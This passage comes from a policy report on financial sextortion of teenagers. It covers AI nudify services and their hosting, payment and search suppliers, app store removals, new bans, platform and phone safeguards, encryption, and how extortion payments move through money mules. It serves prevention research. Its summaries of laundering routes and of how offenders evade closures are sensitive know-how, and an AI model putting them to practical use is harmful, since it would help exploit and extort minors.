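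This price hardly matters to an extorter. Fifty images would cost about $15, and one victim's payment of the median demand, $700, would buy more than 2,000. Measures that only make the images more expensive should have little effect on offenders seeking money, though they may deter a teenager who wants a picture of a classmate.

Five of the 20 sites also sold access to their software for resale, at an average of $92 a month. Several services that look separate can therefore depend on one wholesaler, which stays in business if a reseller is closed. Closing the wholesaler could disable all of them, at least until they found another.

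Estimates of the market's size depend on which sites are counted. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harms, lists 181 websites with a combined 40 million unique visitors a month, counting a person once for each site they used. The list includes general image editors and face-swap tools that lack safeguards. Its ten busiest sites received about 54 million visits a month last winter. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), from Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, gives just over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten of the leading nudify sites that Indicator tracks. The choice of sites probably explains most of this fivefold difference.

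### A few suppliers serve most sites

*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos, reports on Indicator's July 2025 review of 85 nudify websites. According to Ding and colleagues, Indicator put the market's revenue at more than $36 million. Indicator's review, the Institute's survey and the study by Gibson and colleagues used different samples, but all three found that the sites relied on well-known companies.

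| What the service needs | Main suppliers | Sites using them | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting or content delivery | Cloudflare | 104 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Hosting or content delivery | Vercel | 28 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 | Lakatos |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 65 of 181 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
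| Sign-in | Google | 53 of 85 | Lakatos |
| Sign-in | Google | 12 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency | 17 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| Payment | PayPal | 8 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |
| Payment | Credit cards | 7 of 20 | Gibson and colleagues |

A content delivery company keeps copies of a site on servers around the world and shields it from attacks. Two such companies, Cloudflare and Vercel, serve 73% of the 181 sites the Institute studied, so they could disrupt most of the market in a day. The Institute found no sign that these suppliers know what role they play.

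The services could replace some of these suppliers easily. A site that loses Google sign-in can ask for an email address instead, and four of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined let people make images without logging in. Hosting is harder to replace, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that the standard software behind most of these sites lets operators move quickly to another provider. The institute expects lasting disruption only if several providers act together. Nobody has measured how long a move takes or how many customers a service loses during it.

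Operators also prepare for closures. The Institute examined 28 high-traffic sites by hand and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that showed signs of a common operator. An operator with spare addresses can lose one with little disruption. Action against one operator could close several sites, but someone has to identify the operator first. Domain records hide the owner's name for 80% of the 181 sites. The Institute could identify only 14 companies behind them, none of which had registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules.

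### How customers find the services

The Institute's traffic estimates for the ten busiest sites from December 2025 to February 2026 give a rough idea of what search engines and advertising platforms could achieve.

| Where visits came from | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Direct, such as a typed or saved address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
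| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Removing the sites from search results would therefore affect about a quarter of visits, and probably more, because many of the links on other websites are in articles that recommend nudify tools, and people find those articles by searching too. The share should be higher still among new customers, who don't yet know a site they can return to directly. Search engines have more influence over a teenager who has just had the idea than over an offender who already has a favourite site.

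Simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to nudify tools on the first page of results. The Institute also asked six AI chatbots for a list of such tools, and all six refused. The comparison suggests that search engines could do much more, though it is slightly unfair because they also have to serve people looking for news or help on the subject. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to add warnings and steer people away from such tools, according to Ding and colleagues, yet the Institute still found the links in research that ran from December 2025 to March 2026.

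Ads bring few visits directly, but they reach people who were not looking for a nudify tool. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025, but Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for such tools on Meta's platforms that year, at least 9,156 of which had run since 10 September. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted another 4,431 since 4 December. Some led to services that did not deliver the promised nudes, so scammers seem to have joined the trade. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that many came from repeat advertisers that would have been easy to detect.

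Services can also pay other people to promote them. Eight of the 20 sites studied by Gibson and colleagues offered selected users a share of the revenue from customers they brought in, between 25% and 50% at the six sites that disclosed it. One large service claims to have paid out $2.6 million this way. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, could not verify the figure for its report *Don't Look at This Photograph*. Blocking official advertisements does not stop these promoters, because they can post links from their own accounts.

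### How customers pay

Cutting off payments has worked against other online businesses. Gibson and colleagues describe a spam network that received all its money through three banks, and say that identifying those banks helped researchers shut it down. Nudify services are harder to stop this way because most already have an alternative to banks: 17 of the 20 sites took cryptocurrency, and five of those took nothing else.

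Four sites gave a discount of 10% to 20% to customers who paid in cryptocurrency, which suggests that operators prefer it but many customers don't. If card companies refused these merchants, the services would probably lose casual customers, while people who run financial sextortion schemes and already handle cryptocurrency would be little affected.

Card companies may also find it hard to recognise the merchants. The Institute detected names, logos or code from Square on 39 of its 181 sites, Stripe on 27 and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the sites could accept those payments. On the 28 sites it examined by hand, card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank may not see what the customer is buying. One of the 28, with more than a million visits a month, recruits people to accept customers' payments through their own accounts on payment apps, much as money mules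 do.

At least four of the 28 sites accept the in-app currency of the messaging app Telegram, which customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Many nudify bots on Telegram take only in-app payments. For these services, Telegram is the supplier to press, because it runs both the currency and the bots' platform. According to the Institute, however, Telegram seems to remove such bots only after journalists report them, and replacements quickly appear.

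In 2025, attorneys general of 47 states wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, asking them to find and remove sellers of fabricated sexual images and of the tools that make them. Ding and colleagues do not report how the companies responded, and no audit has compared the same sites before and after the letter.

### What happened after closures and removals

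The clearest case of a supplier closing a site is the shutdown in early May 2025 of the largest deepfake pornography site, which had more than 650,000 users. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service, and a loss of data made it impossible to continue. The lost data may explain why the site stayed closed, since with a full backup it could have moved to another provider.

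In February 2018 Reddit banned a community of more than 90,000 people who made fabricated sexual images, and many of its members moved to this site. Nobody has measured where the site's users went after it closed in 2025. Traffic to the ten leading nudify sites in Indicator's count was 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, so demand evidently did not fall after the closure, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether traffic would otherwise have grown faster or slower.

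The closure probably made almost no difference to sextortion. The site published fabricated images and sold custom-made ones, but it allowed only celebrities as subjects, as Cui and colleagues note. An extorter threatening an unknown teenager would have had little reason to use it. The case shows that a supplier can shut down a large site, but a nudify service may be harder to keep closed because it could reopen elsewhere with the same model and would have no archive to restore.

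The evidence on app stores is better documented. *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026 by the US watchdog Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress a woman or put her in minimal clothing. Researchers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", added apps from a journalist's list, and tested them with AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Since 38 apps were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. People had downloaded them 705 million times, and they had earned $117 million. Many are general video, face-swap or dress-up apps, so most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity.

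After journalists and the researchers contacted the companies, Apple removed 27 of the apps, by the watchdog's count, and Google 31. Less than three months later, the same group searched again with seven terms and fresh accounts and found 18 such apps at Apple and 20 at Google, according to Android Authority (2026). Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* adds that 31 were rated suitable for minors, and that the stores sometimes ran ads for such apps and suggested further search terms. This time Apple removed 15 and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

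These numbers don't show how quickly apps returned, because the two searches used different terms and some of the apps found in April may have survived the first round of removals. The Institute's checks are more consistent. Its searches for the usual marketing terms still found many such apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches in June found none. Several rounds of bad publicity therefore seem to have cleared the stores of apps that openly advertise undressing. General-purpose apps that can do the same thing without advertising it are harder to find.

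Pressure can also lead the developers of general-purpose apps to improve their safeguards. The Polish developer of a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads told the Tech Transparency Project that it had released an Android update with stronger checks on uploaded and finished pictures, but that the iPhone update would take longer. A company that earns its money from ordinary customers has good reason to cooperate, whereas a dedicated nudify service would be giving up its only product.

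There is much less evidence on lawsuits. Ding and colleagues list a suit that Meta brought in June 2025 against the company behind a network of nudify services, and action by the San Francisco City Attorney, whose office announced the same month that it had shut down ten websites. No study has tracked traffic to the company's services or checked whether the operators of the ten sites reopened at other addresses. Indicator found nudify advertisements on Meta after June, so the suit did not deter the trade in general, though some of the advertisers may have had no connection with the company Meta sued.

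Another service, which a lawyer was suing in 2025, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. The lawsuit and press coverage did not drive its customers away, though part of the rise could have come from visitors who previously used its other addresses.

### The new bans

Until recently, most laws on fabricated sexual images applied to the people who make or share them. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 US states and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies. California and New York regulate platforms and websites that carry the images, while Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas regulate the tools that create them. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material, while Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the provider of a tool used to make it if the provider lacked reasonable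 safeguards.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove reported images but does not ban nudify tools. Two weeks after Congress passed it, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudify services still using mainstream platforms to reach customers.

The newer bans apply to the services themselves. The EU added one to its AI Act, and according to the European Commission, the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Minnesota passed a law in May that forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting people use it to nudify an image. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, makes it a crime to supply nudification tools. The ways to reach a foreign operator listed in the table are inferences from how the laws work.

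| Measure | Whom it binds | How it could reach a foreign operator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Providers that offer nudify systems in the EU, wherever they are based | Fines, if authorities can identify the operator and collect the money |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Whoever owns or controls the service, but not the developer of the underlying model | A court judgment, which matters mainly if the operator has assets or suppliers in the United States |
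| UK Crime and Policing Act | Anyone who supplies a nudification tool | Arrest or extradition, or action against a company in Britain |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search engines and platforms where users share content, but app stores only partly | Pressure on the services through which customers find the operator |

It is too early to judge the effects of any of these bans, but compliance with an older British rule suggests how foreign operators might respond. Since July 2025, pornographic sites open to people in the UK have had to run proper age checks. On 1 April 2026, the Institute could reach 163 of its 181 sites from the UK, and only two had such checks. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did nothing. If operators mostly ignored a duty to check ages, they are unlikely to shut down because of a British law.

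Some operators have links to countries where prosecutors could act. One of the busiest services has a company registered in England and another in Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. It uses separate companies to collect customers' money and to provide the service. A ban on supplying tools may miss the company that is easiest to find, unless prosecutors can show that both took part in the supply.

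A ban can have more effect through suppliers, because it settles whether the customer's business is legal. A hosting or payment company that previously relied on its own terms of service can cite the law when it closes an account. But none of the four laws in the table clearly requires these companies to close accounts. The Institute considers it unclear whether the UK regulator's powers to disrupt an offending service's business extend to the companies that handle these payments, particularly cryptocurrency firms. It recommends bringing app stores fully within the Online Safety Act.

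### How far extorters depend on nudify services

No study has measured how many extorters get their images from nudify services. Police and journalists often describe an image as AI-generated without saying how the offender made it, as in the case of Eli Heacock, the Kentucky teenager.

The Institute's study of motives doesn't help much with this question. It analysed 109,972 posts about fabricated sexual images on more than 30 platforms and found that people mainly wanted sexual gratification, control over women or public humiliation. Some creators made money by selling images. The study doesn't list extortion as a motive, but this proves little because extorters have little reason to discuss their plans in public.

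The market is also poorly matched to the typical victim of financial sextortion. Nineteen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined specialised in undressing women, whereas most teenagers in reports of financial sextortion are boys. But one operator in the Institute's sample promotes its services to separate audiences by gender and sexual orientation, which suggests some supply of male nudes. Nobody has tested how many services can produce a convincing nude of a teenage boy, and researchers could not do so directly without making illegal images.

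Even if a crackdown on nudify services succeeds, extorters may still be able to get fake nudes elsewhere. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, volunteers make them on request for free. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI imagery on a large freelance marketplace, 82.8% of which advertised features that could be used for deepfakes.

The share of services that close is therefore a poor measure of the share of offenders who stop. If regulators closed 90% of the Institute's 181 sites, 18 would remain, and an offender needs only one. Casual users are more likely to give up, for example when the first page of search results shows no such service, just as they are when image models refuse.

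As a rough calculation, suppose that 20% of sextortion cases against teenagers involve a fabricated image, that nudify services make half of these images, and that a crackdown blocks half of the offenders who rely on those services. If 80% of the blocked offenders succeed another way, the crackdown prevents one case in 100. If only 50% do, it prevents 2.5 in 100, or five if nudify services make every fabricated image. The 20% figure is uncertain, and the other inputs are guesses.

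Tiplines could replace one of those guesses, the share of fabricated sextortion images that come from nudify services, with a minimum estimate based on data. Seven of the 20 sites put a watermark on their images and charge customers to remove it. Gibson and colleagues suggest that bodies receiving reports of abuse could use these watermarks to count which services produce the most reported material. The count would miss offenders who had paid to remove the watermark, but tiplines could still use it to tell suppliers which services to act against first.

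## What can social platforms and phones block before and during the threat?

Most sextortion by strangers runs through a social media account and a phone, however the offender gets the image. Platforms and phone makers can therefore reach a much larger share of cases than the developers of image models can. The table lists their measures in the order of the crime script. Its entries are inferences from the cases described so far, because few of these measures have been tested against sextortion in published studies.

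| Measure | Real image | Fabricated image after contact | Fabricated image, no earlier contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing offender accounts | Works | Works | Works only if the threat arrives through the platform |
| Limiting strangers' messages | Works | Works | Works only if the threat arrives through the platform |
| Hiding friend and follower lists | Weakens the threat | Weakens the threat | Does little if the threat is to tell a workplace or school |
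| Warning when a chat moves elsewhere | Works | Works in part, since the offender may already have a photo | No effect |
| Nudity detection on the phone | Can stop the victim from sending an image | Can only hide images that the offender sends | Can only hide images that the offender sends |
| Detecting threatening messages | Works | Works | Works only if the threat arrives through the platform |
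| Reports to tiplines | Works if the company sees the crime | Works if the company sees the crime | Rarely applies to letters and email |

### Removing offender accounts

An account that contacts hundreds of strangers behaves differently from an ordinary one. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has identified patterns of behaviour associated with sextortion and built automated systems that remove matching accounts. Detecting behaviour doesn't require access to the image, so it can work whether the image is real or fabricated. Meta's investigators also report offenders to police and NCMEC.

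Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. AFP's *Meta removes 1.8 million ‘sextortion’ accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026) reports that Meta deleted another 59,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in Nigeria, which it had linked to three networks in a joint operation with American, Nigerian and Ivorian agencies.

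The count of removed accounts shows that Meta is making an effort, but not how many offenders it stopped. *Meta takes down thousands of Instagram and Facebook accounts linked to sextortion* (Akinwotu, 2024) reports that Meta removed 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria in 2024, and that one network of 2,500 accounts belonged to about 20 people. At that ratio of about 125 accounts per person, 1.8 million accounts would belong to about 14,000 people, though other groups may work very differently.

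The count also doesn't measure how much harm the removals prevented. At its current pace, Meta would remove about 7 million accounts in a year, while NCMEC is on course to receive about 60,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors in 2026. That is more than 100 removed accounts for every report. Meta may have caught most of the accounts before they reached a child, but many could also have been unused spares, accounts aimed at adults, or accounts whose victims told no one. Some may have belonged to innocent people, since Meta describes the accounts only as suspected.

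Removed offenders can open new accounts. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told reporters that "we will see people who will try to come back" (Axios, *Meta takes down 63K romance scammer accounts*, 2024). The total number of accounts removed is less informative than how many people each account had contacted before Meta removed it and how soon the same person returned. Meta could probably estimate both, because it has already traced thousands of accounts to one small group.

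The 2024 removals also included more than 7,000 Facebook accounts, pages and groups that gave tips on running scams. Removing these could slow beginners, but some learn from people they know. The student in Lagos learned from friends, and the young men in Hustle Kingdoms work under an experienced scammer.

### Limiting strangers' messages to minors

A platform can block messages to teenagers from people they aren't connected to. This prevents the first contact, which an offender needs in order to obtain a real image and, in many cases, to make a fabricated one believable. Meta had introduced stricter message settings for teenagers by mid-2024, according to Hemant's *Meta deletes 63000 Nigerian accounts involved in sextortion*.

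The limit's effect depends on what counts as a connection. The student in Lagos found his targets among the people who followed him back, so a rule that lets mutual followers write to each other would still have let him message all of them. A stricter rule could require friends in common or a parent's approval, but it would also make it harder for teenagers to meet people who share their hobbies.

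The limits protect only users the platform knows are minors. Men aged 18 to 24 made 42% of the sextortion reports to Australia's regulator in 2025, so limits for minors would miss a large group of victims even if every age check worked. Age checks also often fail. The Next Web's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026) reports that testers of Australia's social media ban for under-16s found problems at the first age check.

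Britain plans its own ban for under-16s, which ministers expect to take effect by spring 2027. The government has also announced restrictions on contact with strangers on services such as games. The FBI describes typical victims as 14 to 17 years old, so the ban would cover only the younger half of that group.

### Hiding friends and followers

The threat depends on an audience, and a public friend list gives the offender one. Hiding the list weakens the threat in both tracks. In the Australian cases of Zainab and Lincoln, which both involved fabricated images, the offender used, or threatened to use, the victim's Facebook friends as the audience. The picture grids that boys send to Report Remove often include a screenshot of the victim's contacts, which suggests that offenders consider the list worth showing.

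Hiding a victim's list of contacts on the platform once the threats begin is too late, because the offender may already have a screenshot of it. Platforms would have to hide the list by default, including from new followers, since the victim may have accepted the offender as one.

Even when the list is hidden, an offender may find names in comments, tagged photographs or an account on another platform, or may bluff. Hiding it helps least when anyone can look up where the victim works or studies, as with the officials threatened in the Singapore emails. No published study compares victims with hidden and visible lists, but platforms have the data to check whether accounts with hidden lists receive fewer threats or whether their owners report paying less often.

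### Warnings when the chat moves elsewhere

About three quarters of the Scam Survivors reports listed a second location for the conversation. Lauren Coffren of NCMEC told the AP that offenders "immediately connect" and then try to move children to places where the conversation may go undetected, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

When a new contact sends a teenager a phone number, a link or a username for another app, the platform's software can detect this and warn them. In an encrypted chat, the software has to run on the phone. The warning could help because offenders often make their threat within a day of first contact.

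But teenagers also change apps with new friends for ordinary reasons. If the warning appears every time, it will mostly interrupt harmless conversations, and users will learn to dismiss it. It would be more useful if shown only when the other account already looks suspicious. The warning offers less protection against fabricated images because it can't remove photographs the offender has already copied from a profile, though it might prevent a video call that would make the fake more convincing.

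Companies can also warn each other about suspected offenders. Meta's *Combating sextortion and intimate image abuse* describes Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, through which companies share signals about accounts that break their child safety rules. A second platform can then investigate an offender who arrives from the first. This helps only if the second platform takes part, and offenders have some choice over which platform they move their targets to.

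### What happened when TikTok allowed pictures

In 2025 TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on the platform then "skyrocketed", according to data that Canada's Cybertip.ca shared with the AP. TikTok's US company replied that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust. It added that its messages are not end-to-end encrypted, which makes the platform less attractive to offenders.

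The timing fits the crime script. Before the change, an offender who met a boy on TikTok had to persuade him to go elsewhere to send a picture, and some boys would have lost interest before they did. Afterwards, the offender could run the whole scheme in one chat. The change is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a platform's design affects sextortion.

It is still weak evidence that the total number of victims rose. Some offenders may have moved to TikTok from other platforms, so the number of victims may have changed little. Before the change, cases that began on TikTok but ended on another app may also have been counted under the other app. Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC were rising over the same period, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Comparing Cybertip.ca's totals for all platforms before and after the change would help show whether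 the number of victims rose.

### Nudity detection on the phone

Software on a phone can detect nudity in a picture without sending the picture anywhere. It can then blur the image, show a warning or refuse to take or send it. In a sextortion case, a blur or warning leaves the decision to a teenager who believes he is flirting with someone his own age, but a block does not.

Meta announced in 2024 that it was testing "nudity protection" in Instagram messages, a feature that blurs nude photographs that minors send or receive. There seems to be no published study of whether it reduces sextortion. Counting how many people keep it on wouldn't answer the question, because they can still send nude photographs. A useful test would warn some teenagers before they send a nude photograph and block others from sending one, then compare how many in each group later report threats.

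Since 2021, Apple has had a feature that stops children from viewing or sharing nude pictures, and it now works with some other companies' apps. According to *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, age checks Apple introduced this year prevent children from sending or receiving nude images in iMessage and FaceTime. But neither Apple nor Google comprehensively blocks children from taking or sending nude selfies, according to The Star's *UK to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026).

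Blocking users from sending nudes doesn't help when the offender fabricates the image. Filtering incoming images helps a little more. A filter could have removed the nude picture that the student in Lagos used as bait, and it could hide a fabricated nude that arrives with a demand. The written threat would still get through, and a victim who can't open the picture may find it harder to tell whether it is real or fake, or whether it exists at all.

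Even so, a rough calculation favours the phone over the image model. In the NCMEC reports that explained how the offender got the image, the victim had apparently sent one in 70% of cases. Suppose a block stops half of these, and half of the blocked offenders succeed in another way, for example by fabricating a picture:

0.70 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.175

That is 17 or 18 cases in every 100. If 80% of the blocked offenders succeed in another way, the figure falls to seven. At the same substitution rates, the estimates for safeguards in company-run models were 3.8 and 1.5, assuming 20% of cases involve a fabricated image. The 50% block rate is a guess, and the 70% is probably too high now because it comes from reports that end in 2023. As fabrication becomes more common, the block will cover fewer cases and offenders will find it easier to replace the missing picture.

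### The British plan to block nude images

On 8 June 2026 the British government gave Apple and Google three months to detect and block nude images on children's phones and tablets. In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, it promised to make Britain the first country where children could not take, share or view such pictures on a device. Adults could still do so after an age check.

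The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supported the demand the same day. Its *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) argues that blocking would stop new abuse images from being created, but that no single measure is enough. The IWF called again for swift action when it announced that sextortion reports to the Report Remove service had passed their 2025 total of 394, up from 19 in 2022.

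On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the companies had made "significant commitments", including blocking images instead of blurring them, but that these did not match the scale of the problem. She promised a law. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles for it:

- Nobody under 18 can take, view or send nude images, in the camera or in any app.
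- The filters are on by default, without any action by parents.
- Only an adult who has passed a robust age check can turn them off.

Ministers also want nudity blocked in apps that children use. The government hasn't published a timetable or decided which devices the law would cover. It will reconsider whether it needs a law if companies build the protections themselves in the meantime. MPs have since pressed Apple and Google to introduce the technology, as Family Law's *MPs urge Apple and Google to introduce nudity-blocking technology on children’s smartphones* reports.

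Nandy overstated one statistic in support of the plan when she said the IWF believes that 91% of "these images" are self-generated, meaning that the child took them, often under pressure from someone online. The 91% is a share of reports in 2024, and a report can contain many images. In 2025, 85% of reports included at least one self-generated image or video, but only 25% of the individual images and 45% of the videos that the IWF confirmed as criminal were self-generated. These figures cover child abuse material in general, so they are a poor guide to how many sextortion cases the law could prevent.

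The companies and privacy groups have raised several objections. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) argues that Apple's tools are already robust and that its next software version, iOS 27, extends them. That argument is fair for messages between iPhones, but much weaker for the camera and other companies' apps, where the British principles go further.

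Filters also make mistakes, and the companies worry about them blocking holiday photographs and pictures that patients send to doctors. The medical case is more serious, because a teenager might be unable to show a doctor a rash. The rule could also interfere with help for victims, because a child has to submit a sexual image to Report Remove before analysts can act on it. A law that makes sending such images impossible would need an exception for these reports.

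Other critics object to the checks on adults. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, called child protection a noble goal but criticised what it described as digital ID checks and surveillance software. Adults face checks because a phone that protects children by default has to treat all users as children until they prove they are adults.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called on-device scanning "the least evil approach", but warned that it puts in place "an infrastructure to scan content of messages". The government's principles require the phone to block images, not to report them, so the plan is milder than proposals that would alert a company or the police. His concern is still reasonable because a later government could change what the software looks for or what it does with the result.

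### Detecting the threat itself

Once the offender has an image, a platform can still recognise and respond to the blackmail, whether the image is real or generated. Software can look for messages that combine a sexual image, a list of names and a demand, or for an account that sends similar messages to many people. The platform could also train it to recognise the picture grids. The platform can then suspend the sender and show the victim where to get help.

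The measure comes late in the script, but it could prevent some of the worst harm. The boy in Missouri died 90 minutes after the first message. In such a case, a human moderator who reads a report the next day is too late, but an automatic response within minutes might help.

Platforms seem far from doing this. Australia's eSafety Commissioner found significant gaps in how Apple, Meta, Google and others detect sexual extortion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*). Instagram and WhatsApp appeared most often in the regulator's complaint data, and teenagers were also targeted through iMessage and Snapchat (Agarwal, 2026, *Instagram and WhatsApp lead in sextortion reports, iMessage is weaponized against teenagers*). WhatsApp and iMessage are end-to-end encrypted, so their owners can detect a threat only with software on the phone or after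 a user reports it.

Parents could monitor their children's messages instead. On 3 December Meta announced plans to let parents see all the messages their children send and receive on Messenger Kids, its app for younger children. But most victims of financial sextortion are too old for that app, and a 16-year-old would probably move his private conversations elsewhere if his parents could read them.

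### The dispute over end-to-end encryption

NCMEC bases its case against encryption largely on a fall in reports in 2024. The CyberTipline received 20.5 million reports that year, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Coffren (2025) testified to the US Senate that part of the fall came from a new "bundling" feature, which lets companies combine reports about the same viral image. After allowing for this, the fall was still 7 million, or 19%. NCMEC attributes the remaining fall to a handful of platforms reporting less and several introducing end-to-end encryption.

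NCMEC has not published how much of the fall each cause explains. The figure also covers all forms of child exploitation, most of which are unrelated to sextortion. Reports of financial sextortion rose by about 35% in the same year, and the 19% fall can't show whether they would have risen faster without encryption.

Meta finished making encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024. It files more reports to NCMEC than any other company, so its decisions alone can change the total. Meta told the AP that it was aware of the child safety concerns and had waited to make the switch until it had developed safety features that work with encryption. Some measures still work on encrypted messages, including account removal and nudity detection on the phone. But in its reply, Meta didn't say how many cases these features catch compared with reading the messages. Monthly figures for Meta's reports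 from Messenger, before and after the switch, would be the best evidence either side could offer.

FRONTLINE and the AP concluded that steps to increase privacy have made teenagers more vulnerable. The data they present with that conclusion include the Canadian rise on TikTok. TikTok's messages aren't end-to-end encrypted, so the rise is evidence about picture sharing, not encryption.

The argument for encryption is that it protects everyone's private messages from criminals, hostile governments and the company's own staff. For example, a hacker who breaks into a company's servers can't use a teenager's encrypted pictures for blackmail. An exception for child protection would require a way to inspect messages, which a government could later demand that companies use for other purposes. The European Parliament rejected a bill on scanning for child abuse material in March 2026 and revived it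 in July.

When two offenders exchange abuse images in an encrypted chat, neither will report the other, but a sextortion victim can read every message and pass it to the platform. Encryption therefore matters much more when victims are too ashamed or frightened to report. Most never report, which gives considerable weight to NCMEC's argument. It is also a reason to make reporting in the app quicker and less embarrassing, which platforms can do without weakening encryption.

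### What platforms have to report

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, including sextortion, to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. A platform that searches carefully therefore has more to report than one that doesn't, and can appear more dangerous. Thorn found that Instagram filed a clear majority of the sextortion reports in its data, and saw reasons to worry that other platforms were reporting too little.

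The Australian complaints support that suspicion. Telegram and iMessage were among the platforms where people under 18 most often reported threats, yet the AP says that both report even less than Meta does. Encryption may explain this for iMessage, but it is a poor explanation for Telegram, which encrypts only its optional "secret chats" end to end and could examine the rest.

A report can link an account on one platform to victims on another, even if the image is fake, though it doesn't stop the current threat. When a company can't see the crime, it depends on the victim or their family to report it. NCMEC says that, when it knows the reporter's relationship to the child, 94% of the sextortion reports it gets from the public come from the child or a parent, and most of those come from the child.

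## Can payment systems stop the money from reaching the extorter?

When a platform fails to stop a threat, an offender who wants money still has to collect it. The payment usually passes through companies that must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. These companies can act on the payment whether the image is real or fabricated, because the victim pays in the same way.

### How victims pay, and how much

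A notice to banks from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025) describes how victims pay, based on banks' own reports and information from police. Victims often use a peer-to-peer app, which lets people send money to a phone number or email address. The receiving account tends to belong to a money mule, someone who passes on the proceeds of crime. Other victims post cheques, cash or money orders, send cryptocurrency, or buy gift cards and send the offender the codes.

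The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, concluded in *Detecting, Disrupting and Investigating Online Child Sexual Exploitation* that prepaid cards, gift cards and gaming credits account for the largest share of children's payments. *Laundering the proceeds of online child sexual exploitation* (2025), an alert from Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, gives typical amounts for Canada.

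| Victims | Typical payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minors, United States | $10 to $50 | FinCEN |
| Adults, United States | $500 to $2,500 | FinCEN |
| All ages, Canada | CAD 10 to CAD 200, with smaller amounts from younger minors | FINTRAC |
| Children, several countries | €50 to €1,500, with a first payment usually under €250 | FATF |

Repeated payments can cost a victim far more than these amounts. FATF describes a Dutch boy who paid €590 to two bank accounts in 63 minutes. Another boy paid €5,900 in a series of transfers that began with €1. That first payment showed the offender the name on the boy's bank account, which led him to the boy's Facebook page. A payment app that hid the payer's full name from strangers would have made this harder.

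Offenders often open with a large demand and then bargain, according to FinCEN. This helps explain why the median demand in the Scam Survivors reports, $700, is much higher than what American minors usually send. Eli Heacock's blackmailer asked for $3,000 and received $50.

The FBI received nearly 55,000 reports of sextortion and other extortion in 2024, with losses of $33.5 million, or about $610 per report. The Knysna-Plett Herald (2026), a South African newspaper, reports that the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, with losses of $44 million, or about $590 per complaint. The figures for the two years don't cover exactly the same crimes. Both averages include people who paid nothing, so the average loss among those who paid is higher.

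In an American indictment, prosecutors allege that a group based in Delaware and Côte d'Ivoire tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people, mainly young men, and obtained about $1.9 million through peer-to-peer apps alone. If the group threatened at least 2,000 people, it would have received an average of no more than $950 from each through those apps. The business depends on many modest payments, so a company has to recognise many small crimes to have much effect on it.

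### Money mules and the route abroad

A mule typically keeps 20% of the money, according to FinCEN. Some mules answer advertisements for jobs as "transaction managers", and others have personal ties to the offenders. FATF found that offenders also commonly force victims who run out of money to become mules. eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* reports that offenders, many of them overseas, use earlier victims' bank accounts to receive money and appear local.

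The mule may move the money through several accounts, withdraw it as cash or convert it into cryptocurrency. The combined sum then goes to the offender's country through a money transfer company or a cryptocurrency wallet. If the victim paid with gift cards, the mule can spend them on phones, computers or luxury clothes and post the goods abroad.

The Canadian teenager says he paid close to $2,000, but the student in Lagos says he received a few hundred dollars. The mule's 20% fee explains only part of the difference, since it would have left the student about $1,600. The student took gift cards, which can lose value when resold, and either he or the teenager may have misremembered or misstated the amount.

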